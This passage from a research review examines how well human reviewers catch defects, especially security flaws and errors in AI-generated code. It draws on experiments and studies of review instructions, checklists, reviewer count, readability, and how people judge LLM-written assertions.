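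That is still a very large effect for one instruction. Similar developers reading the same code can be 12% or 54% effective, depending on what they think they are looking for.

The reasons people gave for missing the vulnerabilities help explain this. In the ordinary group, most of those who explained missing the password leak said they were concentrating on something other than security or had overlooked it. The one person who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Lack of knowledge was a more common reason for missing the weak algorithm, which ten people in that group said they didn't have the knowledge or experience to recognise. Three said such problems weren't their responsibility, and one of them assumed somebody else would do a security assessment.

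More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment didn't finish it, and those who did may have been more conscientious than most reviewers. The researchers also tried to remove every problem from the code except the two vulnerabilities, so the study can't show whether people who concentrate on security miss more ordinary bugs. If they do, an unmeasured loss offsets part of the gain.

A 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues had a similar result. Many developers missed a common, easily detected vulnerability when reviewing a change. After the researchers told all the developers that the change contained a vulnerability, a significant number of those who had missed it found it. Since everyone got the warning, some of them might have succeeded only because they looked a second time. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem by comparing separate groups who each reviewed the code once.

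### Checklists

Neither checklist significantly improved on the plain instruction, even though the tailored one had only seven questions and was written with these two vulnerabilities in mind. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 said it helped. Others ignored it or looked at it only after finishing the review. A checklist can't replace knowledge. Asked whether the code uses a strong algorithm, a reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong will answer yes.

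With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Reviewers with the tailored checklist detected the weak algorithm seven percentage points more often than those without one, which could be chance or a small real effect. The older studies that Braz and colleagues review had mixed results. In one experiment, students using checklists found more issues and reported half as many false positives, but other experiments found no significant difference from unguided reading. Checklists may help students more than professionals because students have less idea where to start. There is much stronger evidence for telling reviewers what to look for than for giving them a checklist.

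### What developers say they check

Professionals also seem to need a reminder to look for security issues. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, first asking which kinds of issue they looked for in reviews, without mentioning security. Nine named security. After the survey mentioned it, 111 said that they always considered it.

Most respondents (105) worked on security-sensitive software, and 126 worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security. A company that asked its developers whether they checked for vulnerabilities would therefore get a reassuring answer from most of them. The experiment suggests that their first answer is a better guide to how they behave, because reviewers missed seven out of eight chances to find a vulnerability when nobody mentioned security.

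### Security defects in Chromium OS

Experiments use small changes and volunteers, so studies of real projects are also useful. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system for Google's laptops, and compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one.

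The 516 security defects that reviewers caught and the 374 they missed come from separate searches. Dividing 516 by the total of 890 gives 58%, but this isn't a reliable catch rate because it depends on how well each search worked. To find the successful reviews, the researchers searched about 405,000 reviews for comments with any of 105 security-related words and checked the results by hand. To find the failures, they started from 239 security defects that developers had later fixed and traced them back to the changes that had introduced them. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered.

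What the data can show is which types of defect reviewers are relatively good or bad at finding.

| Type of security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 |
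| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

There were about seven catches for every miss among race conditions, but eight misses for every catch among unchecked inputs. If the keyword search for successful reviews overlooked the same share of catches for each type, a more thorough search would not change this contrast. But the share probably differed. The keywords included "race" and "racy", so comments about race conditions were easy to find, while a reviewer who asked "what if this is empty?" might have raised an input problem without using any of the 105 keywords.

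Even allowing for that, the differences are large, and Paul and colleagues explain them plausibly. A reviewer can see a dangerous function or a wrong buffer size in a few lines of the diff. But to notice that a program uses a resource after releasing it, the reviewer has to know what happens in code that the diff may not show, and some input problems only become apparent when the program runs. Human review is therefore weakest at catching defects that depend on how distant parts of a program interact.

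Alfadel and colleagues (2023) studied ten popular JavaScript projects. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), reviewers raised security problems in only a small fraction of pull requests, and developers resolved most of these problems during the review. The counts don't show whether the projects had few security defects or the reviewers noticed few of them.

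### Change size, reading speed and experience

Reviewers do worse on larger changes. In the Chromium OS data, the number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught the defect. Each additional directory was associated with about 24% lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.76). Changes that touched many directories also tended to involve more files and more lines, so it's unclear which of the three makes defects harder to catch. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and Greiler found that the share of useful comments fell as changes grew, noticeably from about 20 files upwards. The two studies measured different outcomes at different companies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

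The evidence on reading speed is weaker than the advice about it suggests. Wagner reports that several authors recommend inspecting about one page, or 300 words, an hour, but adds that nobody understands well what happens when inspectors read faster or slower. In a study of Chromium OS, longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect. However, the study measured the time from the start of the review until the developers merged or abandoned the change, so a change that waited over a weekend counted as a long review even if somebody read it in five minutes.

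In the 2022 experiment, which timed the review task, people who spent longer were significantly more likely to find the password leak, but not the weak algorithm. Longer interruptions were associated with a lower chance of finding the leak. Participants chose their own pace, so careful people may have both read slowly and found more. If so, forcing a careless reviewer to slow down would help less than these results imply. Slow reading probably helps, but these studies don't establish a speed above which a review becomes worthless.

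Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that people who had carried out many reviews were more likely to miss a security defect. This may be because projects send the hardest changes to their most experienced reviewers, or because these reviewers are overloaded. But reviewers were more likely to detect a defect when they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews. Together with the rise in useful comments at Microsoft, this suggests that a project should look for a reviewer who knows the code rather than the one who has done the most reviews.

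### Adding more reviewers

Adding reviewers can catch more of the defects that a single reviewer misses. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given defect, close to Wagner's median, and they read the change independently, two reviewers would find 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the defects and three would find 1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

These numbers are lower when reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Suppose half the defects are easy to find and half are hard, and every reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. A single reviewer still finds 30% on average, but two reviewers find 75% of the easy defects and only 19% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. In a worse case, each reviewer finds 60% of the easy defects and can't see the hard ones, so no number of reviewers can find more than half of the defects.

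| Number of reviewers | All defects equally hard (30%) | Half at 50%, half at 10% | Half at 60%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 50% |

For two reviewers with the same chances, the share they find together is

2p − p² − v

where p is the average chance of finding a defect and v is the variance of that chance across the defects. When all defects are equally hard, v is zero and the formula gives 51%. The more the defects differ in difficulty, the larger v becomes and the less the second reviewer adds. The Chromium OS table suggests that in practice they differ a great deal.

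The formula also assumes that each reviewer tries as hard as they would alone. In practice, people may read less carefully when they know somebody else is reading too, like the participant who assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Paul and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of reviewers and the chance of catching a security defect, though projects may assign more reviewers to difficult changes, which could hide any benefit of adding them. According to Braz and colleagues, a 2013 study by Edmundson and colleagues concluded that manual security review could be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

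In the 2022 experiment, 3% of people in the ordinary group found the password leak and 21% found the weak algorithm. If three such people reviewed the change independently, the chance that at least one would find the leak would be about 9%, and for the weak algorithm about 51%. A single reviewer told to look for security problems had a 46% chance of finding the leak and a 61% chance of finding the weak algorithm. For these two defects, then, one reviewer with the right instruction did better than three without it would, at about a third of the cost. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of beforehand, because the instruction has to name what the reviewer should look for.

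## How readability and maintainability affect what reviewers find

The form of the code, as well as the instructions, affects what reviewers find. Developers have long assumed that clean code is easier to review. Some developers who review AI-written code report that its neatness makes them less careful, so neat code might make some defects easier to find and others harder.

### Readability, maintainability and their measures

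Readability is how easily a person can understand code, and maintainability is how safely a developer can change it. Code can have one without the other. For example, if a billing program has the same tax rate typed into five short, clearly named functions, each is easy to read, but a developer who updates the rate may miss one. A dense formula may take an hour to understand but still be safe to replace if it sits in a single function with thorough tests.

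Researchers measure readability by asking people to rate code, testing whether they understand it, or timing them on a task. *Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated how readable and understandable they found test cases from open-source projects. A person can give a high rating to a function they have misunderstood.

Maintainability is harder to measure because the changes lie in the future. Tools often estimate it from the code itself with a formula called the Maintainability Index. A common version is

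index = (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171

L is the number of lines. C, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the code, which grows with every branch and loop. V, the Halstead volume, grows with the number and variety of symbols. A higher score is supposed to mean the code is easier to maintain.

Halving both a program's lines of code (L) and its Halstead volume (V) raises its maintainability index by about 8.7 points on the 0–100 scale, whatever the code does. A programmer can thus raise the score by deleting input checks. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, therefore do not treat a high score as evidence of better engineering.

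### Experiments on names and other features

The evidence on names is the most relevant to review because two experiments timed developers as they looked for a defect. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt gave 72 professional C# developers code whose variable names were single letters, abbreviations or full words. The developers found defects 19% faster with full words. The results showed no advantage for short names, even though they take up less working memory.

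In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and Holt had 88 Java developers look for defects in code. The developers found a semantic defect, an error in what the code means, about 14% faster when identifiers had longer, more descriptive names. They also spent more time on the lines before the defect and changed reading direction less often. The names made no difference when developers looked for a syntax error, which doesn't require deep understanding of the code. The benefit was clear only among the more experienced developers.

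Both results concern speed, and greater speed may not raise the share of defects that reviewers find. People in such experiments know there is a defect to find, while a reviewer doesn't know whether a change contains one and stops reading when it seems fine. Good names might help her examine more of the change in the same time, or just lead her to approve it sooner.

The evidence on nesting is less direct. Nesting means putting one condition or loop inside another, so the reader must remember all the outer conditions to know when the innermost line runs. In human-written Java, Improta and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.49 between nesting depth and the number of warnings from a static analysis tool. The correlation fell to 0.15 after they controlled for code length, so most of it came from deeply nested code being longer. These figures don't establish whether reviewers miss more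 defects in nested code, because nobody reviewed the code.

Some constructs are confusing even in short code. If a function takes two numbers in a row, a call such as `set_limits(120, 80)` doesn't show which number is the upper limit, and a reviewer can easily overlook a swap. Warnings about such parameters were the most frequent kind in the human-written C code that Improta and colleagues analysed. These warnings flag code that could confuse readers, but the researchers didn't test how often it did.

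Comments can help by giving the reviewer something to compare with the code. If a list is sorted by urgency according to its comment but by name in the code, one of them must be wrong. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, warn that developers may use uncommented AI-written code without fully understanding it. They do not count the defects that better comments would expose.

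Other experiments did count defects, but they varied how a code change was shown to reviewers rather than the code itself. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises one by Hanam and colleagues, in which 11 practitioners and students used a tool that showed which other parts of a program a change affected. They reviewed quickly and found more bugs, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because so few people took part.

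For *First Come First Served* (2022), researchers planted two unrelated defects in a five-file change. Some participants saw one defective file first and the other last, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. Nobody told them about the defects. According to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, participants had substantially higher odds of finding a defect in the file they saw first. The code was identical in both orders, so the difference must come from the reviewers, most likely because their attention flagged.

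### Two ways that form could matter

If reviewers miss defects because their attention runs out, clear code should help. A reviewer who doesn't have to work out what `tmp2` holds has more attention left for the logic. Schankin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since descriptive names helped only when the task required understanding the code.

Poor code could also distract reviewers from checking what the code does. Bad names and overlong functions are easy to spot and comment on, and a reviewer who has left a dozen remarks about style may feel that she has done the job. Most review comments at Microsoft concerned maintainability, which is consistent with this, but it could also mean that the changes contained few functional defects. Comment counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so an experimenter would have to plant the same functional defect in a tidy and an untidy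 version of a change and compare how many reviewers found it. The naming experiments come close to this design, but they measured time rather than how many reviewers found the defect.

Both mechanisms predict that reviewers will find a larger share of the defects in clean code. If AI-written code is cleaner than human-written code, reviewers should find a larger share of its defects, provided they read it as closely.

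### What AI-written code looks like

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects with versions written by gpt-3.5-turbo (then the model behind ChatGPT), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The models worked from little more than each function's docstring, a short description of what it should do. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with a smaller vocabulary and an average of nearly seven fewer lines per function.

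The AI-written code also triggered more security warnings than the human-written code. In Python, the analysis tool flagged 5.6% of the human-written functions and between 5.7% and 8.0% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human-written functions, 6.1% of Qwen's and 19.6% of DeepSeek's.

The September 2026 comparison by Improta and colleagues comes from the same team and reuses the Python and Java functions, so it does not independently confirm the earlier study. It extends that study with about 280,000 C functions, for which gpt-oss-20B replaces gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives averages per function, with the three models combined.

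| Language | Lines (human / AI) | Cyclomatic complexity (human / AI) | Maintainability Index (human / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 60.6 / 68.5 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 59.8 / 66.7 |
| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 52.1 / 62.2 |

The models score 7 to 10 points higher on the index, roughly what any code would gain if its length and volume were halved. Improta and colleagues think the AI-written functions are shorter because they leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. This is plausible, but they didn't run the code. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because a human author may have responded to a bug report by adding a check that the docstring doesn't mention.

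If they are right, the omissions matter for review because a missing check leaves no suspicious line in the diff. Reviewers of Chromium OS missed far more failures to check input than they caught. The AI-written code also wrote sensitive information to log files. DeepSeek's Java had 30,031 warnings for this weakness, compared with 3,736 in the human Java. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, almost every reviewer who was not instructed to consider security missed such a leak. These models therefore often made the kinds of mistakes that people tend to overlook.

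C is especially important for safety because many embedded devices run on it, and there the human code had the most high-severity warnings. Many concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. But the human functions were also much longer. Dividing the warnings by the approximate number of lines gives a different picture:

| Author of the C code | High-severity warnings | Per thousand lines (approximate) |
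|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 5.8 |

All three models look safer than people when warnings are counted per function, but only gpt-oss-20B does when they are counted per line. The count per function is fairer if the models' shorter functions do the whole job; otherwise, the count per line is. Nobody tested what the functions do, so the study doesn't show which count is fairer. The models' code also triggered more warnings about race conditions than human code did.

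All these figures count static analysis warnings, not confirmed defects. Nearly half of the warnings about human-written Python code came from one rule against using parts of a program marked as internal. Open-source developers often break this rule on purpose. The analysis tool also assigned the severity ratings, and no one checked whether an attacker could exploit the code.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows how a warning can be harmless. ChatGPT wrote a function to find how often the most frequent suitable piece of a text occurs, given a minimum and a maximum length. The function never uses the maximum, so an analyser would flag it. But the maximum can't change the answer, because every long piece contains a shorter one that occurs at least as often. In another function, an unused input could mean that the model left out a requirement, so a reviewer has to work out whether the warning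 points to a real defect.

The models in these comparisons are also old, so Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks that had given the earlier models trouble. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C. Its code drew 933 defect warnings and the human code drew 947. It still did worse on security, with at least one security warning in 30% of its functions, against 23% of the human ones. In Python, 7.5% of its functions had a high-severity warning, against 1.5% of the human ones. Extremely short functions may therefore be a trait of older models, although these tasks aren't typical and the test didn't cover agents that run and revise their code.

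Repetition also makes code harder to maintain, since a developer who fixes one copy of a mistake may overlook the others. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran detectors of AI-written text on eight projects and found extensive duplication in the code that the detectors flagged. This is weak evidence because the researchers had no record of which code was really AI-written. The share of code that the detectors flagged also fell between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI coding tools.

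### Which bugs reach the reviewer

Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of bugs in AI-written code, published up to June 2026. Functional bugs, such as wrong logic, appeared in 106 of the studies, and syntax errors in 61. These figures don't measure how common each type of bug is, because a study that found one logic error counts as much as one that found a thousand. Most of the studies used GPT models, and fewer than a tenth covered Claude or Gemini.

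Reviewers also see a different mix of bugs from the one a model produces, because a compiler rejects most syntax errors and tests catch many crashes. The remaining bugs are disproportionately those where the code runs without an error but gives a wrong result. The survey describes a lease agreement written as a blockchain program that treated the lease's US dollar amounts as Ether, a cryptocurrency.

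Gao and colleagues cite an online survey in which Tambon and colleagues asked 34 practitioners and researchers about bugs in AI-written code. Respondents said that most kinds were easy to identify, but that misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were harder to diagnose. In all three, the code may be a good solution to a slightly different problem.

### Surface plausibility

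Reviewers can miss even a large error in code that looks plausible. The following Python function is meant to warn a nurse when a syringe in an infusion pump has 15 minutes or less to run.

```python
WARNING_MINUTES = 15

def needs_refill_warning(volume_ml: float, rate_ml_per_hour: float) -> bool:
    """Return True if the syringe will run out within the warning time."""
    if rate_ml_per_hour <= 0:
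        return False  # a stopped pump is not emptying
    remaining = volume_ml / rate_ml_per_hour * 3600
    return remaining <= WARNING_MINUTES
```

A reviewer who skims this code sees a named constant, units in the input names, an accurate description and a sensible check for a stopped pump. The multiplication by 3600 makes the author seem careful about units. The code also passes two obvious tests, giving no warning for a full 50 ml syringe and a warning for an empty one.

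A syringe with 5 ml left at 20 ml an hour will be empty in 15 minutes, so the function should return True. Instead, it divides to get 0.25 hours, multiplies by 3600 to get 900 seconds, and returns False because 900 is greater than 15. The nurse gets no warning until 15 seconds before the syringe is empty, when about 0.08 ml is left.

A reviewer who traced the function with a full syringe would get the right answer and miss the mistake, whereas a value at the limit would expose it immediately. The function is tidy, but its most important name leaves out the unit, which makes it less readable than it looks. If the comparison were written as `seconds_remaining <= WARNING_MINUTES`, the mismatch would be visible.

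Defenders of readable code and practitioners who distrust polish may therefore both be right. The chance that a reviewer finds a defect like this is roughly the chance that she traces the logic multiplied by the chance that she finds the defect when she does. Suppose she traces untidy code 80% of the time and finds half the defects when she does, so she finds 40% overall. Suppose also that when she traces clean code, she finds 70% of the defects. If she traces it just as often, she finds 56% overall. If the polish reassures her and she traces it only 40% of the time, she finds 28%. With these numbers, she finds more defects in clean code as long as she traces it more than 57% of the time.

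The naming experiments show how well people find defects when they read closely, because participants told to find a defect will read closely whatever the code looks like. The evidence on whether reviewers read closely in the first place comes mostly from developers' reports in surveys and articles. None of these studies directly tests whether polish makes reviewers less careful. A direct test would plant the same functional mistake in a polished and a plain version of the code, then give people an ordinary review task without mentioning defects. It would also have to vary separately whether reviewers believe that an AI system wrote the code, since that belief might make them suspicious even if the polish makes them relax.

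## Whether people notice when AI-written code is wrong

Some researchers showed people real mistakes made by a language model and counted how many they noticed. Others gave reviewers the same code with and without a note that AI had helped write it, to test whether the belief alone changes how people review.

### Judging statements that a model wrote

The most direct measurements involve assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true at a certain point and stops the program with an error if it isn't. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result, for example that a sorted list is as long as the original. Since people can't read everything that agents write, some researchers propose that people check a few assertions and let the computer test the code against them. This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from a wrong one.

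Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge postconditions written by an older OpenAI model. Each person saw ten short functions with descriptions and one postcondition per function. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the postcondition described it correctly. The researchers varied whether the postcondition was correct and whether the comment explaining it was accurate, incomplete, too strict, wrong or absent. They recorded each person's answers, confidence and time taken.

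Participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones. They leaned towards acceptance, approving about 62% overall. Someone who approved 62% without reading them would have rejected only 38% of the wrong ones, so reading helped, though not by much.

The practical benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. If 10 out of 100 postconditions were wrong, a developer at these rates would approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Checking would reduce the share of wrong postconditions from 10% to about 7% of those approved, but the developer would also reject more than 20 correct ones.

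### One wrong assertion, step by step

The largest gap between correct and wrong postconditions came from a function that takes two lists and returns the values they have in common, sorted and without repeats. With its variables renamed for clarity, the wrong postcondition is:

```python
assert result == sorted(
    [x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1]
)
```

It goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then sorts the values it has kept and checks that they equal the result. Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The postcondition works through the first list as follows:

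| Value in the first list | Also in the second list? | Times it appears in the result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | No | 0 | No |

The postcondition has now built the list [1, 1]. This doesn't equal [1], so the program stops with an error even though the function is correct.

The condition at the end of the line never removes a repeat, although it seems to. It counts how often a value appears in the result, where every common value appears once anyway. Neither example in the function's description has a repeated value in its first list, so the postcondition passes both, and a programmer who checked it against them would have approved it. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Each postcondition received about 14 answers on average, so the percentages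 for a single function are rough.

All the wrong postconditions in the experiment rejected some correct behaviour. In use, they would cause false alarms, which a developer would probably notice eventually. A postcondition that accepts incorrect behaviour is more dangerous because it raises no error when it fails. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a function that should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The model's postcondition checks the answer only when the function returns True, so it would never raise an error if a faulty function always returned False.

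The researchers asked participants to rate how completely each postcondition covered the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the postcondition could detect. In a safety-critical program, misjudging completeness could matter more than failing to spot false alarms.

### Confidence and explanations

Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the postcondition was correct or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Asking these programmers how sure they were would therefore not have helped a team leader decide which judgements to check again.

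People who spotted a wrong postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. The first group may have done better because they read more carefully, but finding a mistake may also just take longer. In a follow-up study, Kaufman and Murali asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they judged five postconditions each. When the programmers decided a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an input that would break it, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

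Explanatory comments didn't help overall, although the researchers had predicted that they would. This matters for review because models routinely explain their code. Accuracy was significantly lower when the comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions than when the comment was accurate (p = 0.037), though this result is less certain than the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong postconditions (p < 0.001). Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, a difference the researchers treat as anecdotal. Confidence was higher with incomplete comments (4.25) than with none (3.99).

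The experiment included no human-written postconditions, so it does not show that people are worse at judging a model's work than a colleague's. The participants may have trusted AI too much, or the logic may have been hard to check no matter who wrote it. For a function that matches brackets, 82% of people rejected the wrong postcondition but only 18% accepted the correct one, which counts against a general tendency to accept. The functions were also short, and the models are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones could be harder to see.

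### The mistaken belief of understanding

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of confidence. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise the change is likely to fail. Spinellis calls this requirement a control gate. When an AI system has written the change and it has passed the automated tests, this gate is missing, so the reviewer can approve the change in the sincere but mistaken belief that she understands it.

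Reviewers also have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis argues from psychology that people do this badly. In the research he cites, students greatly overestimated how deeply they could explain the workings of a sewing machine or a photocopier. He suspects that the same illusion applies to algorithms and software designs. He adds that a model's fluent code looks more trustworthy than it should, and that automation bias makes people check less.

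Spinellis offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and part of it applies to all code review. A reviewer can also approve a colleague's change without understanding it. But the colleague had to work through the code to write it, so at least one person probably understood it. If a developer submits an agent's code without working through it, perhaps nobody has understood it. Spinellis therefore makes a better case that review has lost a safeguard, the author's understanding of the code, than that reviewers have become worse.

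The assertion experiment supports his view of confidence but not his view of experience. He expects junior programmers to be at greater risk because people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience, knowledge of Python or use of AI tools predicted accuracy. Their participants had an average age of 27, so the experiment provides little evidence about engineers who have spent decades on one system.

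Thinking aloud may help people judge code more accurately. The ten programmers who did so in the follow-up study got 39 of their 50 judgements right, or 78%. In the main experiment, people judged the same five functions correctly only about 56% of the time, given the same mix of correct and wrong postconditions. But the follow-up also used different people, had an observer present, and gave every postcondition an accurate comment. Still, people who have to explain why code works may notice when they can't. The programmers were wrong in seven of the 12 judgements where they relied at least partly on intuition.

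### What beginners do with faulty code

Two studies of students show how people can misread faulty code and what helps them repair it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 university students who had taken one programming course read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a model's code for the function and predicted what that code would return. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers had warned the students about possible bugs.

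The students predicted all three outputs correctly in 59% of the tasks when they worked from the description, but in only 32.5% when they worked from the code. They did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code. For example, one function should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cab" and "dog" should become "bac" and "god". The faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, so it returns "cab" and "dog". A student who knows what the function is for and sees the reversing and sorting may write down "bac" and "god" without following the last step.

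Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work as described.

Professionals would do far better on the same tasks. More than half of the students met Python features they hadn't learned, and someone who can't read a line mostly has to guess what it does from the description. But professionals may also start from the description. Most of the programmers who thought aloud in Kaufman and Murali's study read the description or comment first, then looked in the code for what they expected. An experienced reviewer could make the same mistake as the students on a change too long to trace line by line.

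*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 917 students in an introductory C programming course. The students described a small task to an AI assistant, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and received its code. Whenever the code was correct, the researchers' software tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as increasing the count by two each time instead of one.

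Most students who chose to edit a faulty first answer themselves got the code working without asking the assistant again. The share was 92% when the bug had been planted and 63% when the assistant had made the mistake itself. The planted bugs were probably easier to repair because each was a small change to a correct solution, whereas the assistant's own mistakes often came from misunderstanding the task.

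These figures measure how well students repaired code they knew was wrong. Their teachers had warned them that the code was likely to be wrong, a failing test then confirmed it, and the students could run their corrections as often as they liked. Professional developers with a failing test would presumably do at least as well. But when a defect reaches a reviewer after the tests have passed, she has no such warning and must suspect the code before she can repair it.

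### What reviewers do when they believe AI wrote the code

Many reviewers say they are more suspicious of code when they know an AI system wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI systems. About 65% said they had less initial trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. The share who said they would block a change while doubts remained rose from 19% for human authors to 44% for AI. These answers are self-reported, and may describe how people would like to review code rather than how they do.

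In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects dating from before October 2021. In two of the files, however, a header attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool and showed the supposed prompt. The researchers rotated these labels so that some reviewers saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

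Researchers measured how long reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Shorter jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading rather than scanning. Reviewers looked longer at labelled passages, especially complex ones. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage, but made little difference on very short or simple ones. The length of the jumps stayed the same throughout.

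Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time didn't make the reviews more thorough, but their measure can't quite establish this. A reviewer who reads a passage twice in the same way takes longer without changing how far her eyes jump, and she may notice something on the second reading. They also cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs. However, 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the prompt with the code.

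If 15 seconds was a 60% increase, the reviewers looked at those 25 lines for only about 25 seconds without the label and 40 seconds with it. At the pace Fagan recommended for preparing an inspection, 25 lines would take 12 minutes. The gap is very large, though this comparison exaggerates it because the eye tracker counted only the moments when the eyes were still and Fagan's rate was for systems programming.

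Of the 32 reviewers, 12 said they applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on the code's logic, while those who trusted it more looked mainly at style and consistency, because they expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people. The more trusting reviewers could spend more time on the code and still be less likely to find a functional defect.

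### Ratings, acceptance and the effect of a label

At Microsoft, a brief disclosure of AI use had no detectable effect on reviewers' opinions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in all. The researchers randomly varied whether the commit message said the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. They asked the reviewers to rate both the code and the author.

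The AI disclosure changed ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06), so any real effect was probably small. It also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the number of comments. Reviewers did, however, judge code by its author's seniority, rating identical code as less readable and less secure when they believed a junior engineer had written it.

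The result may not apply to code written by agents, because the disclosure said that AI had assisted with the code, which left a named colleague as the author. The disclosure was a single sentence, and the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. Nearly all of these engineers also used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study of a large Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools rated engineers as less competent for using AI.

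Neither the eye-tracking study nor the Microsoft experiment reports what share of the defects people found, although the researchers had planted faults in the code for both and could have calculated it. Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. At Microsoft, some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. The participants who left none may have missed every bug, or they may have seen no reason to report bugs in an experiment.

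Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues that did measure mistakes. The researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This fits Monperrus's claim that reviewers approve changes that would take too much effort to check.

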